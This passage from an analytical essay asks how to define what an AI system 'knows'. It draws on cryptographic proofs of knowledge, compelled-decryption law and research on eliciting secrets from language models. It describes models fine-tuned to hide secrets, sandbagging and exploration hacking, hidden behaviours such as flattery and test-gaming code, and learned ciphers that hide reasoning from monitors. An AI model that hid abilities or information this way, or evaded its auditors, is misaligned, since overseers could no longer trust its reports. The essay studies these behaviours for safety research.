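If a predictor of this kind lets somebody steal the diamond, its developer might say that the predictor didn't know about the deception and therefore hid nothing. Both the cost-based and the use-based definition could support that defence. Christiano anticipated this defence in ARC's post and warned that using "knowledge" this way while the term remains so vague "facilitates sweeping all failures into the gaps that we don't understand". He wanted to prevent an AI system from competently disempowering people whether or not it knew it was doing so.

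He is right that the owner's loss is the same either way. A smoke alarm that can't detect carbon monoxide isn't hiding anything from the family, but they still need protection from the gas. People may also be tempted to settle the definition after the accident, when they already know which answer would clear them. A developer who had promised only that the model would report everything it knew could keep that promise even though the vault had been emptied.

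What the system knows still matters for choosing a remedy. If a predictor represents the tampering but doesn't report it, better training might produce an honest reporter. If no efficient method can tell tampering from safety, rewarding honest answers won't help, because there is no honest reporter for gradient descent to find. Christiano makes this point and adds that interpretability would fail for the same reason. The owner would do better to install more cameras of different kinds, so that deceiving them all is harder than guarding the diamond.

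Christiano doesn't want to give up on defining knowledge either. One of his fallback plans is to find a definition on which the dangerous systems do know what they are doing, design methods that work for such systems, and then check that a given system is one of them. He finds it hard to believe that a capable AI system could understand human faces as poorly as the Fermat test understands primes. Being prime is close to a bare fact about a number, whereas a room with a diamond in it has parts that a good predictor would have to keep track of. This is a reason to expect the problem to be rare in practice. But it is a claim about how predictors work, so somebody has to test it on the predictor in question, and it can't be settled by choosing a definition of knowledge.

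## How cryptographers define what a machine knows

Cryptographers need a definition of "knows" because many of their systems have to establish whether the machine at the other end of a line knows a secret. A bank's computer does this whenever somebody logs in to an account. *How a cryptographic definition of “knowledge” can help us understand the Fifth Amendment* (Scheffler, 2021) uses the working rule that you know something if you can output it, as you know your phone number if you can say it. Scheffler admits that this isn't quite the ordinary meaning, since someone who can produce a drawing doesn't "know" the drawing. Cryptographers have had precise versions of the rule for machines since the 1980s.

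### Conversations that convey no knowledge

Cryptographers began with the opposite problem of how to tell that somebody has learned nothing. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) asked how much knowledge a person must give away to prove a theorem. For example, you can prove that a road map allows a round trip through every town exactly once by showing somebody such a trip, but then they also learn the route.

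They answered that a conversation conveys no knowledge to a listener who could have produced one just like it without help. In their example, a reporter is deciding whether to phone a police officer about a crime. If the reporter can generate the same conversations at a typewriter as the call would produce, with the same probabilities, there is no point in calling. "The same" here means computationally indistinguishable, so no efficient algorithm can tell the two apart. If the officer reads out a thousand random bits, the reporter receives a thousand bits of information but no knowledge, because anyone can generate random bits by tossing coins.

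The definition also allows for partial success. A conversation conveys at most f bits of knowledge if some efficient imitation of it is

> at most 1 − 2⁻ᶠ distinguishable from the real conversation

When f is 0, no feasible test has a noticeable advantage. A reporter who can produce an honest conversation with probability ¼ may learn up to two bits by calling.

Other theories of knowledge at the time assumed that everyone knows all the logical consequences of their information, which is the problem of logical omniscience again. Goldwasser and colleagues rejected this assumption and wrote that knowledge is relative to a model of computation with specified resources. They limited the listener to polynomial time and noted that other limits would also work. So their definition made knowledge relative to the elicitor from the start.

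In one of their examples, only 1 and 4, of the numbers below 15 that share no factor with 15, are squares modulo 15, meaning remainders left when a square number is divided by 15. For a modulus of 600 digits whose factors are secret, nobody knows an efficient way to tell the squares from the rest. Suppose a prover with unlimited computing power wants to convince Ben that 2 is not a square modulo 15. Ben secretly picks a number, say 7, and squares it, which leaves a remainder of 4. He then tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he sends the prover 4, and if tails, he multiplies by 2 and sends 8. The prover has to say how the coin landed.

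If 2 is not a square, Ben's number is a square exactly when the coin landed heads, so the prover is always right. If 2 were a square, Ben would send a random square either way, and the prover could only guess. The chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is less than one in a million.

Ben learns nothing else as long as he follows the rules, because he knows each answer before he hears it. But he could cheat by sending a number he picked himself. The prover's reply would tell him whether that number is a square, which he had no feasible way of finding out on his own with a 600-digit modulus.

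The remedy is for the prover to reply only after Ben has shown that he already knows the answer, which requires a definition of what Ben knows. In *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge*, Bellare and Goldreich (1992) recall Leonid Levin's complaint about a similar proof that Goldreich had helped to write. Levin complained that everyone explained the proof by saying that one party first shows it knows the answer, but the formal argument did not include this idea. Goldreich replied that the definitions needed to express it did not exist yet.

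### Schnorr's protocol

A login method that Claus Schnorr published in 1989 illustrates the definition. Anna's secret is the number 7. She raises 2 to the power 7, which gives 128, then divides by 23 and gets a remainder of 13. The bank has this remainder. With numbers of realistic size, nobody knows a feasible way to recover the secret from the remainder on an ordinary computer.

Since 2¹¹ leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 23, adding a multiple of 11 to an exponent of 2 doesn't change the remainder. Anna logs in as follows.

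1. She picks a random number, called a *nonce*, say 3, and sends the bank 2³ = 8.
2. The bank picks a random challenge from 0 to 10, say 2.
3. Anna multiplies her secret by the challenge and adds the nonce. This gives 3 + 2 × 7 = 17, which leaves 6 after division by 11, and she sends the 6.
4. The bank checks that 2⁶ and 8 × 13² leave the same remainder after division by 23. Both leave 18.

In general, with nonce r, secret x and challenge c, the answer is

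> s = r + c · x (mod 11)

and the bank checks that 2ˢ matches 2ʳ × (2ˣ)ᶜ.

Suppose somebody has complete control over when Anna's machine runs. They let it send the 8, save its state, send the challenge 2 and get the answer 6. Then they put the machine back into the saved state and send the challenge 5. The machine still has the nonce 3, so it answers 3 + 5 × 7 = 38, which leaves 5. Subtracting one answer from the other removes the nonce:

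> x = (6 − 5) / (2 − 5) = 1 / (−3) = 7 (mod 11)

(Modulo 11, −3 is the same as 8. Dividing by 8 is the same as multiplying by 7, because 8 × 7 = 56, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11.) Cryptographers call this procedure an *extractor*, and they call returning the machine to an earlier state *rewinding*. The extractor can recover the secret from any machine that can answer two challenges after sending the same first number, whatever its program looks like. This is why cryptographers say that such a machine knows the secret.

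The bank can't rewind Anna's machine, and it gets only one answer for each nonce. It could have made up such a conversation without Anna. For example, it can start by choosing the challenge 4 and the answer 10, then work out that the first number must be 16, because 2¹⁰ and 16 × 13⁴ both leave a remainder of 12. If the bank picks its challenges at random, invented conversations have exactly the same probabilities as real ones, so by the 1985 definition Anna's login conveys no knowledge. The bank also couldn't use its records to prove to anyone else that she had logged in.

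An impostor can't log in by the same trick, because they must commit to the first number before the bank chooses the challenge, whereas someone inventing a conversation can choose the challenge first. The extractor can rewind the machine and give it a different challenge after the same first number, which the bank can't do. This is why the machine can demonstrably know the secret while the bank learns nothing about it.

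A dishonest bank might choose its challenge by a rule that depends on the first number. To imitate that conversation, someone would have to guess the challenge in advance and start again after each wrong guess. This takes 11 attempts on average when there are 11 possible challenges, but it is infeasible when there are 2¹²⁸, so with that many challenges this argument covers only a bank that chooses at random.

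### The definition and its knowledge error

Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir gave one of the first formal definitions of a *proof of knowledge*, and Martin Tompa and Heather Woll gave another. Bellare and Goldreich found both inadequate for some of the uses that people had made of them. Their own definition has a verifier V (the bank), a public input x (the 13), and a relation that says which secrets fit which inputs. A prover who has the right secret must always be able to convince V. The main condition is this:

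> There is one extractor K such that, for every prover P and every x that has a secret, if P convinces V with probability p(x) > κ(x), then K, given x and the ability to run P, outputs a secret for x in an expected number of steps of at most
>
> |x|ᶜ / (p(x) − κ(x))

Here |x| is the length of the input and c is a constant. The *knowledge error*, κ, is the success rate a prover might reach without knowing anything. In the small version of Schnorr's protocol, κ is 1/11, because an impostor can prepare for one of the 11 challenges and succeed if the bank picks it, as in the invented conversation.

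By the formula, extraction may take longer when a machine succeeds only slightly more than 1/11 of the time, but never impossibly long. Suppose a machine gives correct answers half the time. It must then be able to answer two or more of the 11 challenges for at least 45% of its first numbers. The extractor tries all 11 on one first number, and moves on to a new one if it gets fewer than two correct answers. On average it needs at most about 24 questions. If the machine succeeds only 10% of the time, it may be able to answer two or more challenges for as few as 1% of its first numbers, and the extractor may need about 1,100 questions. If it succeeds exactly 1/11 of the time, there may be nothing to extract.

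Bellare and Goldreich prove that running the protocol m times in a row reduces the error from κ to essentially κᵐ, so three logins reduce an error of 1/11 to about 1/1,331.

The earlier definitions required an extractor only for provers whose success rate stays above 1 over some fixed power of the input's length, which leaves out some provers whose success rates aren't negligible. Suppose a prover succeeds on puzzles of length n with probability 1/nᵏ, where k is a feature of the puzzle that can be arbitrarily large but also takes each small value again and again. Large values of k push the rate below 1 over any fixed power of n, but the recurring small values keep it from being negligible. This matters for a service that decrypts a message only for people who have shown that they already know its contents. Proving that the service gives nothing away requires an extractor for every customer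 who might get through, including those who rarely do.

The bound is still on the average running time, so a few runs can be very long. Goldreich's *Strong Proofs of Knowledge* later gave a version with a strict limit.

### Who the elicitor is

This definition specifies its elicitor, the extractor, more precisely than the cost-based definition does. The extractor runs in polynomial time, except that it is allowed longer with provers that seldom succeed. It can start and restart the machine and choose everything the machine receives, but it cannot read the machine's program or its random choices. Bellare and Goldreich withheld these because they wanted to define the knowledge a machine demonstrates in the conversation, which may be less than everything it knows.

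The same extractor must also work for every prover. If each prover could have its own, the extractor for Anna's machine could just contain the number 7. The cost-based definition needed the same precaution, so that "Paris" could not be built in.

With the elicitor fixed in this way, Anna and Ben can no longer disagree about whether the machine knows the secret. The answer doesn't depend on which of them is asking, on the price of GPUs, or on whether the extractor needs 24 questions or 24 million. Knowledge is still relative to an elicitor, but cryptographers chose the same one for everybody. They could do this because they wanted to prove security against any feasible attacker, and the difference between Ben's laptop and a data centre doesn't matter for that.

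The choice leaves out the second clause of the cost-based definition, which requires that using the machine save the elicitor much work. With a modulus of 23, anyone can find Anna's secret by trying 11 exponents, so an extractor could ignore her machine and still satisfy the cryptographers' definition. Bellare and Goldreich use this to show that if a search of t steps can find the secret and the knowledge error is below 1/(2t), the error can be treated as zero. For secrets of realistic size, adding the clause would make little difference, because finding them without the machine is infeasible.

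The definition puts no limit on the machine's computing power. A prover with unlimited power may know facts that nobody could deduce even in doubly exponential time, but an ordinary extractor can still get them with little computation by querying the prover.

The definition also connects extraction with use. The Codex paper inferred a capability from success at a task that requires it, but gave no general way to show that a task does require it. For Schnorr's protocol, there is a proof that a machine can pass the bank's test more than one time in eleven only if it has the secret in extractable form. Defining knowledge by how hard it is to extract and defining it by use must therefore give the same answer here.

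### Networks as provers

It is impossible to rewind a person, but anyone with a network's weights can routinely rewind it by saving the activations after the first message and continuing from there twice. Bellare and Goldreich describe a prover as a function that takes the conversation so far and gives probabilities for the next message. A language model has the same form, and a user rewinds it by editing an earlier message in a chat to get a different reply, provided the system keeps no hidden notes.

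The locked file stores a ciphertext without its key. A sound test for knowledge of the sentence about Dover accepts the file no more often than the knowledge error allows, so nobody can conclude from the conversation that it knows the sentence. If Anna connects her key, the file and the key together can pass. Similarly, Ben's machine can log in every time by forwarding the bank's challenges to Anna's computer and returning her answers. Extracting the secret then requires rewinding both computers, so the pair of machines knows the secret.

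Snoogle's signature classifier is in the same position as the bank. It has the equivalent of the 13 and can check answers, but it never produces one. If it could convince a verifier that it knew the signing key, an extractor could recover the key from it, and the signature scheme would be broken.

Failing the test doesn't show that a network lacks the secret. If the number 7 is stored openly in the weights of a network that can only plan train journeys, the network can't answer a single challenge, although Ben could read off the secret in minutes. The network knows the secret under the cost-based definition (at realistic sizes) but not under the use-based one. The cryptographers' definition doesn't settle this case, because we can draw conclusions from it only when a network passes the test.

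### What a government knows about an encrypted drive

American courts face a related question when the police have a suspect's encrypted computer and ask a judge to order her to unlock it. The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to testify against themselves, and some actions count as testimony. For example, a suspect who obeys an order to bring a plane ticket confirms that the ticket exists, that she has it and that it is the right one. Since *Fisher v. United States* (1976), courts have allowed such orders if everything the action implies is a "foregone conclusion", something the government already knows.

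Scheffler and Varia (2021), in *Protecting Cryptography Against Compelled Self-Incrimination*, define this as in the example of the reporter and the police officer. The government must write a program, called a *simulator*, that produces the same result as the suspect's action using anything in the world except the contents of her mind. The suspect may then choose every detail that the evidence leaves open, in her mind and in the world, to make the simulator's task as hard as possible. If no feasible test can distinguish the simulated result from the real one, the government may compel the action.

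This is the second clause of the cost-based definition, applied alone. The government may use the suspect's mind as a source of information only where it could have done without that source.

The definition agrees with all three Supreme Court decisions on the doctrine and with five leading decisions of the appeals courts, none of which involve encryption. Scheffler (2021), in *Decrypting legal dilemmas*, her doctoral dissertation, goes through them one by one. These are some of them:

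| Case | What the government wanted | What it could do without the suspect | Could it compel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fisher* (1976) | Tax papers prepared by an accountant | Search a few known places and have the accountant identify the papers | Yes |
| *Doe* (1984) | Business records | Little, as it couldn't show that he had them | No |
| *Hubbell* (2000) | Documents in 11 broad categories | Not decide which papers belonged in them | No |
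| *Ponds* (2006) | A lawyer's letters to courts and prosecutors | Produce its own copies | Yes |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because somebody has to translate the facts of each case into mathematics. In *Fisher*, the Supreme Court relied partly on the fact that accountants usually prepare papers of this kind. In *Hubbell*, it refused to infer that a businessman has the usual business records. Scheffler takes each court's view of the evidence as given, so the definition doesn't explain why such an inference was acceptable in *Fisher* but not in *Hubbell*.

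In another case, *Greenfield*, the appeals court thought the government could have compelled a man to hand over his expired passport in 2001. By 2013, when the government issued the summons, it could no longer show that he still had the passport. Time made the sentence in *Scientific American* easier to decode, but it can also reduce what a government can produce by itself.

Under this definition, the government can't compel decryption if the key exists only in the suspect's mind and there is no other way to get the files, because no efficient simulator can produce them. If there is a backup, or the manufacturer keeps a spare key, or the government has a costly but feasible way to break the encryption, it can order the suspect to decrypt the files instead. A more capable government is therefore entitled to more help. Scheffler leaves it to the courts to decide how much computing the simulator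 may use, and calls this arguably the most important setting in the definition. With no limit, the simulator could break ordinary encryption, and the suspect would lose most of her protection.

*Can the Government Compel Decryption?* (Cohen, Scheffler and Varia, 2022) replaces simulation with verification. The government has to show beforehand that the suspect can do what it asks, and have a way of checking afterwards that she did, but it doesn't need to be able to produce the result itself. On this approach it can usually compel her to enter a password, for example by ordering her to get the computer past the login screen by any means she likes. Some encryption programs also accept a second, "duress" password that opens a harmless set of files. The government could then make her enter one of the two, but she could choose which, unless it knew of particular files that the right password would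 reveal.

The two approaches differ most clearly over a *hash*, a short fingerprint that is easy to compute from a file but infeasible to turn back into the file. A government that has only the fingerprint can recognise the file but can't reconstruct it. It may not compel the suspect to hand over the file under the simulation test, but it may under the verification test if it can show that she has it. The auditor of Snoogle's classifier faced the same gap between recognising and producing, but here the gap determines whether someone has to unlock evidence against herself. I don't expect cryptography to settle which ability should count as the government's knowledge, since Scheffler and Varia helped to write both definitions.

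Legal scholars and judges also disagree. *Compelled Decryption and the Privilege Against Self-Incrimination* (Kerr, 2019) argues that entering a password implies only that the suspect knows it, so the government may compel a suspect to enter one if it can independently prove that knowledge. By 2022, the highest state courts had split over orders to enter a password (allowed in Massachusetts, refused in Indiana) and orders to disclose the password itself (allowed in New Jersey, refused in Pennsylvania), as Cohen and colleagues report. The simulation test fits the decisions about paper documents, but the decisions about encryption conflict too much for any definition to fit them all.

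### One network, and facts that nobody can check

A standard about growth is as uninformative about a single network as it was about RSA-129. For the single input 13, the program "print 7" is a very fast extractor. The definition excludes it only because an extractor must also work for infinitely many other inputs.

Some proofs of knowledge are convincing only because the prover has too little computing power to cheat. For these, Bellare and Goldreich relax the condition and require the extractor to work only on inputs above some length, which may depend on the prover. A network with keys of one fixed length could always fall below that threshold, and then the theorem guarantees nothing about it. The extractor for Schnorr's protocol is more useful here than the general definition because its steps can be counted. At the small size, anybody who has a network that passes the bank's test half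 the time can extract the secret with about 24 questions, and this result doesn't rely on what happens as the numbers grow.

This definition is harder to apply when the answer can't be checked. An extractor that outputs 7 can raise 2 to that power and see that it gets 13. Passwords, keys and prime factors can also be checked, but an owner who has only the camera can't check whether the diamond is still in the SmartVault. That question also has a yes-or-no answer, so a program could print the right one just by printing both. To test an extractor for such facts, the owner needs many questions with known answers, and has them only for the easy scenes.

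The bank's test also comes with a proof that a machine can pass it regularly only if the secret can be extracted from it. Such a proof is hard to reproduce elsewhere. Nobody has proved anything similar about the vault's predictor and the tampering, and the Fermat test is a reason not to assume that a similar result holds.

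## Language models trained to keep a secret

There is a proof that anyone who can rewind Anna's login machine can extract its secret. Nobody has such a proof for a language model, so researchers train a model to use a piece of information and deny having it, then test who can extract it. They teach the model the secret through ordinary fine-tuning, without any cryptography, and fine-tune it further to withhold the secret.

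### A word, an instruction and the user's gender

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of secret-keeper:

- The first plays a guessing game. It gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. The word isn't in the training data either, so the model had to infer it from examples of hints.
- The second follows a coded instruction in its prompt, such as to answer in the style of a telegram, and won't reveal what the instruction was.
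- The third answers every user as a woman (or, in another version, as a man). It will give the iron intake recommended for women, for example, but if the user asks, it replies that it can't tell their gender.

The researchers first checked that the models used their secrets. When told to pick any word and hint at it, the first model usually picked its secret word. All three models did about as well on such tasks as an ordinary model with the secret in its prompt, so by the use-based definition they know their secrets.

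A smaller language model, the elicitor, then tried to guess the secret. It received a description of the kind of secret to look for, one exchange with the secret-keeper and, in some trials, the result of a special query. Two kinds of query worked best. One supplies the first words of the secret-keeper's reply, such as "My secret is", and lets it continue. The other has the secret-keeper write the user's next message instead of its own.

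In other trials the elicitor had information from the activations. One method, the *logit lens*, applies the network's last step to a middle layer to see which words the model would rank highest if it stopped there. Another uses a *sparse autoencoder*, which splits the activations into many features that people can label.

The figures are the elicitor's success rates when somebody asked for the secret outright. For the instruction, the figure is instead a score for how close in meaning the best of five guesses came.

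| Secret | From the reply alone | With the best special query | With the best reading of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 1% | 7% | 4% |
| Instruction | 13% | 97% | 52% |
| User's gender | 50% | 98% | 87% |

The secret word looks well hidden for two reasons. The model can refuse to answer without using the word internally, so its activations often don't contain the word when it refuses. Fine-tuning had also strongly suppressed the English word itself. Cywiński and colleagues got the word far more often when they asked for it in another language and supplied the start of the reply.

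Asking for a hint instead of the word also helps. The elicitor guessed the word 42% of the time from a hint alone, and 85% of the time when it also had activations. So for the same word in the same kind of network, success ranged from 1% to 85%, depending on what the elicitor asked for and could see.

The researchers also tried activations from the models before fine-tuning. These didn't help the elicitor find the word or the gender, so it must have been getting those secrets from the fine-tuned network. The instruction, by contrast, is written in Base64, a standard way of representing data as letters and digits, which needs no key. Anyone with the prompt and a computer can decode it instantly, so by the second clause of the cost-based definition, the network doesn't know the instruction for them. The researchers deliberately chose an elicitor that couldn't decode Base64.

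### Readers trained for the purpose

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a copy of a language model to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. When tested on the same models trained to keep a secret, an oracle named the secret word correctly 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. For the instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. Training an oracle took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion, and the same oracle works on many fine-tuned versions of that model.

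Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that oracles did worse at naming a secret when they were trained on the secret-keeper's own activations. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret. A simple probe could still find the word inside the oracles that failed to name it, so the information had reached them and they had learned not to report it. An auditor who relied on such an oracle could wrongly conclude that the secret was absent.

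Someone who also has the original model can compare it with the fine-tuned one. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for words that fine-tuning has made more likely. For a model whose secret word was "smile", these words included "selfies", "photographers" and "emojis".

### Abilities behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues had earlier done the same with abilities. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), they fine-tuned models to do a task well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to answer like a much weaker model. They locked the models' ability to write code, solve mathematics problems, answer multiple-choice questions and find mistakes in programs.

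Their definitions resemble the cost-based one. Under them, a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and the capability is hidden from anyone who doesn't know such a prompt. A prompt that includes a French–English dictionary doesn't show that the model can translate, because the prompt supplies the ability.

The researchers then tried to recover the abilities without the password. For tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the lost performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model so little to learn from. Fine-tuning on examples from one subject often restored performance in other subjects, even when each subject had its own password.

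Recovery was only partial when the examples came from a weak model that made many mistakes. When the researchers had no examples but could mark answers right or wrong, they used reinforcement learning, which has the model try many answers and strengthens the good ones. This often worked, but it failed when the locked model's answers were so poor that there was almost nothing to strengthen, as in mathematics. Small models locked from the start of their training, rather than by later fine-tuning, needed two to four times as many examples.

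Later tests made reinforcement learning look less dependable. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to avoid good answers even while being rewarded for such answers. One model normally passed about 65% of coding tests, but about 20% when the prompt contained a sign of a safety evaluation. Reinforcement learning hardly changed the 20% figure for the most strongly locked version. Another locked model got worse at biology questions during the training meant to improve it.

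Fine-tuning on correct examples still worked. It restored the biology answers in 10 training steps and the coding ability in about 100. The coding examples came from a smaller model, after the researchers had removed its poor solutions. On a modest budget, then, the strongly locked model counts as knowing how to do the coding tasks if the elicitor has a set of correct solutions, but not if the elicitor can only grade the model's attempts and train it on those grades with the method tested.

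Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, instead tested whether an auditor can tell that a model is hiding an ability at all. One team prepared five models. Two hid abilities, and three were harmless but had odd behaviors meant to arouse suspicion. A second team spent up to 160 hours questioning the models and examining their activations, and classified only one of the five correctly. With up to 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune the models, it classified two correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

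Yet fine-tuning on one correct answer restored full performance in both of the models with a deliberately hidden ability. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that somebody had hidden an ability. The ability was easy to extract, but it was hard to establish that somebody had hidden it. These were also separate things to find out about the clothing shop's network, although both were hard to get from its weights.

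*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also uses a stronger lock, one that alters the model's internal representations as well as its answers. It reports that supplying the start of the reply partly recovers the hidden ability.

### Why these secrets are cheap to extract

A password-locked model already contains the ability in working order. The password only turns it on, and fine-tuning can do the same, whereas Anna's key supplies something that the locked file lacks. The model with the secret word is similar to the password-locked model, because it needs the word in some usable form to give hints about it. Both models are closer to the self-decrypting file than to the locked one.

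A program can use a fact without making that fact readable. The obfuscated classifier used its key to compute nearly every answer, but no feasible method could extract the key. These experiments provide no evidence that ordinary fine-tuning hides information this well.

Extracting a trained secret costs far less than opening Anna's locked file. Eric Lu's figures for factoring RSA-260 work out at about $3.50 per GPU-hour. At that price, training an oracle for the 70-billion-parameter model would cost about $320, and many of the successful queries cost less than a cent. Factoring the number that protects Anna's file would take about a trillion GPU-years, or about $30 quadrillion. Raising the budget from $1,000 to $1 billion can therefore change the verdict on a trained secret, but not on the locked file.

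### How often somebody succeeds

These results suggest that somebody with a modest budget can usually extract a secret that ordinary training has hidden. The strongest evidence against this comes from *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026). They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to admit to it. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, investigated the models. It made ten guesses after each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was correct.

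It succeeded 35.5% of the time by chatting alone and 58% of the time with the best tool, which gives the model many pieces of text to continue. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate was 22%, and no tool beat chatting alone by more than about two percentage points.

This investigator had a harder task than Cywiński and colleagues' elicitor because it had to work out what to look for. The elicitor was told to look for a word, an instruction or a gender. One model the investigator studied cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. A tool for reading the model's activations pointed to features about programming competitions and the format of their test data, but the investigator still didn't guess the behaviour. The cost-based definition starts from a given fact p, so it leaves out the effort of thinking of p in the first place.

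The averages also hide large differences between tools. Some models gave nothing but praise to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Chatting rarely exposed this, but when the investigator had the models write users' messages, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. This method took little effort, but an investigator who doesn't yet know the answer can't tell which tool will work.

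The wording matters too. Cywiński and colleagues tried ten ways of beginning the reply about the user's gender, and the success rate ranged from 45% to 88%. They could pick the best because they knew the right answer. Someone investigating an unfamiliar model would have to choose the wording by testing it on other models and hope it also worked on this one.

Secrets that researchers plant may also be easier to find than those that arise in other ways. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese models that refuse to answer or give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. They compiled over 1,500 facts and asked two Qwen3 models each of 90 questions ten times. One model revealed 26% of the facts at first, and 73% after fine-tuning on examples of honesty unrelated to the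 censored subjects.

Some of the other 27% may be facts that this model never learned, because the list came from a different model. No method stopped the false answers completely. Having the model write the user's message worked best for all three secrets in the table, but here it did worse than simply asking.

So "usually" seems fair if the elicitor knows what to ask, can try several methods and, for a hidden ability, has at least a few correct examples. The SmartVault's owner has no correct examples for the scenes that matter most. Greenblatt and colleagues give a similar warning about abilities that exceed those of the people who would have to demonstrate them. More experiments of this kind also can't fill one gap in the evidence, because researchers can only count failures to find a secret when they already know it is there.

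### Strong hiding without a designer

Could training produce a secret as well hidden as Anna's without anybody planning it? A network can have properties that nobody can feasibly find, such as the collisions in honestly trained networks with a random first layer, but those networks never use the collisions. The harder case is a fact that the network relies on but no feasible elicitor can extract.

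The main technical obstacle is depth. A language model produces each piece of text in one pass through a fixed number of layers, 80 in the Llama model that many of these experiments used. Decrypting one of Anna's messages in the usual way takes about 2,000 squarings, each of which needs the result of the one before. According to AISI, methods of *steganography* (hiding a message inside ordinary-looking text) that have strong cryptographic guarantees also usually need much deeper circuits than one pass provides. AISI considers it unclear whether a network could learn such circuits and whether gradient descent would favor them.

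Depth doesn't rule it out altogether. Snoogle's random waves hid a key behind a single layer, and Draguns and colleagues built a cryptographic backdoor into a language model, but people designed both. Kaneko's experiment is more relevant to ordinary training, and its models failed to learn the hard trigger rule.

Training a model to withhold a secret also rewards it only for defeating the questions used in that training, not other methods of extraction. That would explain why the model that wouldn't say "gold" in English could still give the word away in another language. AuditBench offers similar evidence, since more effective training against confessions made its models harder to investigate. If developers trained models against every method they had, including those that read activations, the models might become much harder to read. Their secrets still wouldn't have cryptographic protection,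 because somebody could invent a better method, as with any network that is merely hard to understand.

A model that reasons in writing can get around the limit on depth, because it runs another pass for each piece of text and later passes can use the text from earlier ones. AISI cites two 2025 papers, by Skaf and colleagues and by Karpov and colleagues, as evidence that models can develop ciphers without being taught one. This is the best evidence so far that models can learn to hide information without anyone designing them to, but a cipher that a casual reader can't decode may be far weaker than RSA.

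The model also has to be able to read its own cipher, so whatever it uses for decoding must be in its weights or in the text. Someone with access to the model can therefore try to get a translation, even though the text alone may be unreadable to them. AISI suggests that a model might occasionally translate such reasoning into plain language, but expects many false alarms, in which the translation describes the model doing something bad when it isn't. An elicitor would then have to put effort into telling true translations from false ones, as well as into getting them.

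## Is it a fault that knowledge depends on who is asking?

A model that reasons in its own cipher can read its notes even when nobody else can. But under the cost-based definition, relative to a reader who can't decode the notes, the model doesn't know what they contain. Many people would take this as evidence that the definition is flawed. They might object on several grounds, which need different answers.

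### The spy who won't talk

Knowledge seems to be a state of whoever has it. A captured spy who keeps a password secret through a week of questioning knows it the whole time, however skilful the interrogators are. If Anna can extract a secret from a network and Ben can't, it seems natural to say that the network knows the secret regardless of who is asking.

A property can depend on a second party and still be objective. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs but not, in ordinary amounts, to people. Its chemistry and the way each body breaks it down explain both facts, so nobody has to decide whether it is poisonous "in itself". Similarly, the weights and an elicitor's resources together determine how hard it is for that elicitor to extract a fact. There is also no single agreed meaning of "know" to appeal to. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, applied five philosophical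 definitions to language models and surveyed about a hundred people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. The two professions preferred different definitions.

This reply shows that the relation between a network and an elicitor is real, but it doesn't show that "knowledge" is the right name for it. The spy's case suggests that "readability" would be a better name.

### A password on the file

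Another complaint is that, under this definition, a model would lose knowledge when somebody encrypts it and gain knowledge when a stranger buys more computers. Suppose a company puts a password on a language model's backup. A thief who steals it can't extract anything, so for the thief the model no longer knows the capital of France, but it would be strange to say that the password made the model forget.

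The file is distinct from the network. Without the password, the thief has a list of numbers that won't run as a language model, so he lacks the whole network, not just one fact. Once the company decrypts the backup, the model works exactly as before.

Anna's locked file is different, because the programmer encrypted one sentence inside a network that still runs, and left out the key. This network can't plan a journey to Dover, as the one in the plain file can, so encryption can remove knowledge in an ordinary sense. But Anna can still read the sentence, so under the cost-based definition the network has lost no knowledge relative to her.

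The stranger's computers are easier to explain. They change the relation between the network and the stranger, much as a birth can make someone an aunt. But in practice, a developer who certifies that a model doesn't know how to make a nerve agent would be making a claim about everyone who might ever obtain the weights, including people who haven't bought their computers yet, and nobody can check that.

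### When better hiding counts as ignorance

The objection that matters most to AI safety researchers is that, at a fixed budget, the cost-based definition would count a model that hides things better as knowing less. This is perverse if the investigator wants to catch models hiding things. In the AuditBench experiments, for example, more effective training against confessions made the models harder to investigate.

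The definition can even make hiding impossible. Suppose we say that a network hides a fact p from an elicitor E if the network knows p but E can't extract it within the budget. If "knows" means "knows for E", this becomes

> N hides p from E = (E can extract p within the budget) and (E cannot extract p within the budget)

which is never true. Every model would then obey a rule against hiding things from its overseer, including the SmartVault's predictor.

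The best reply is to add a second elicitor. A network hides p from its overseer if it knows p relative to the second elicitor but not relative to the overseer. Greenblatt and colleagues defined hidden capabilities this way. Better concealment then widens the gap between the effort the two elicitors need to extract p, so it counts as more hiding instead of less knowledge.

This reply depends on who the "somebody else" is. If it is an unbounded elicitor, then the collisions in honestly trained networks with a random first layer count as hidden, although nobody put them there and the networks never use them. If it is a person with a password, the reply doesn't cover what a predictor learned about tampering during ordinary training, because nobody holds a password to that. The remaining candidate is the network itself.

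### Naming the elicitor

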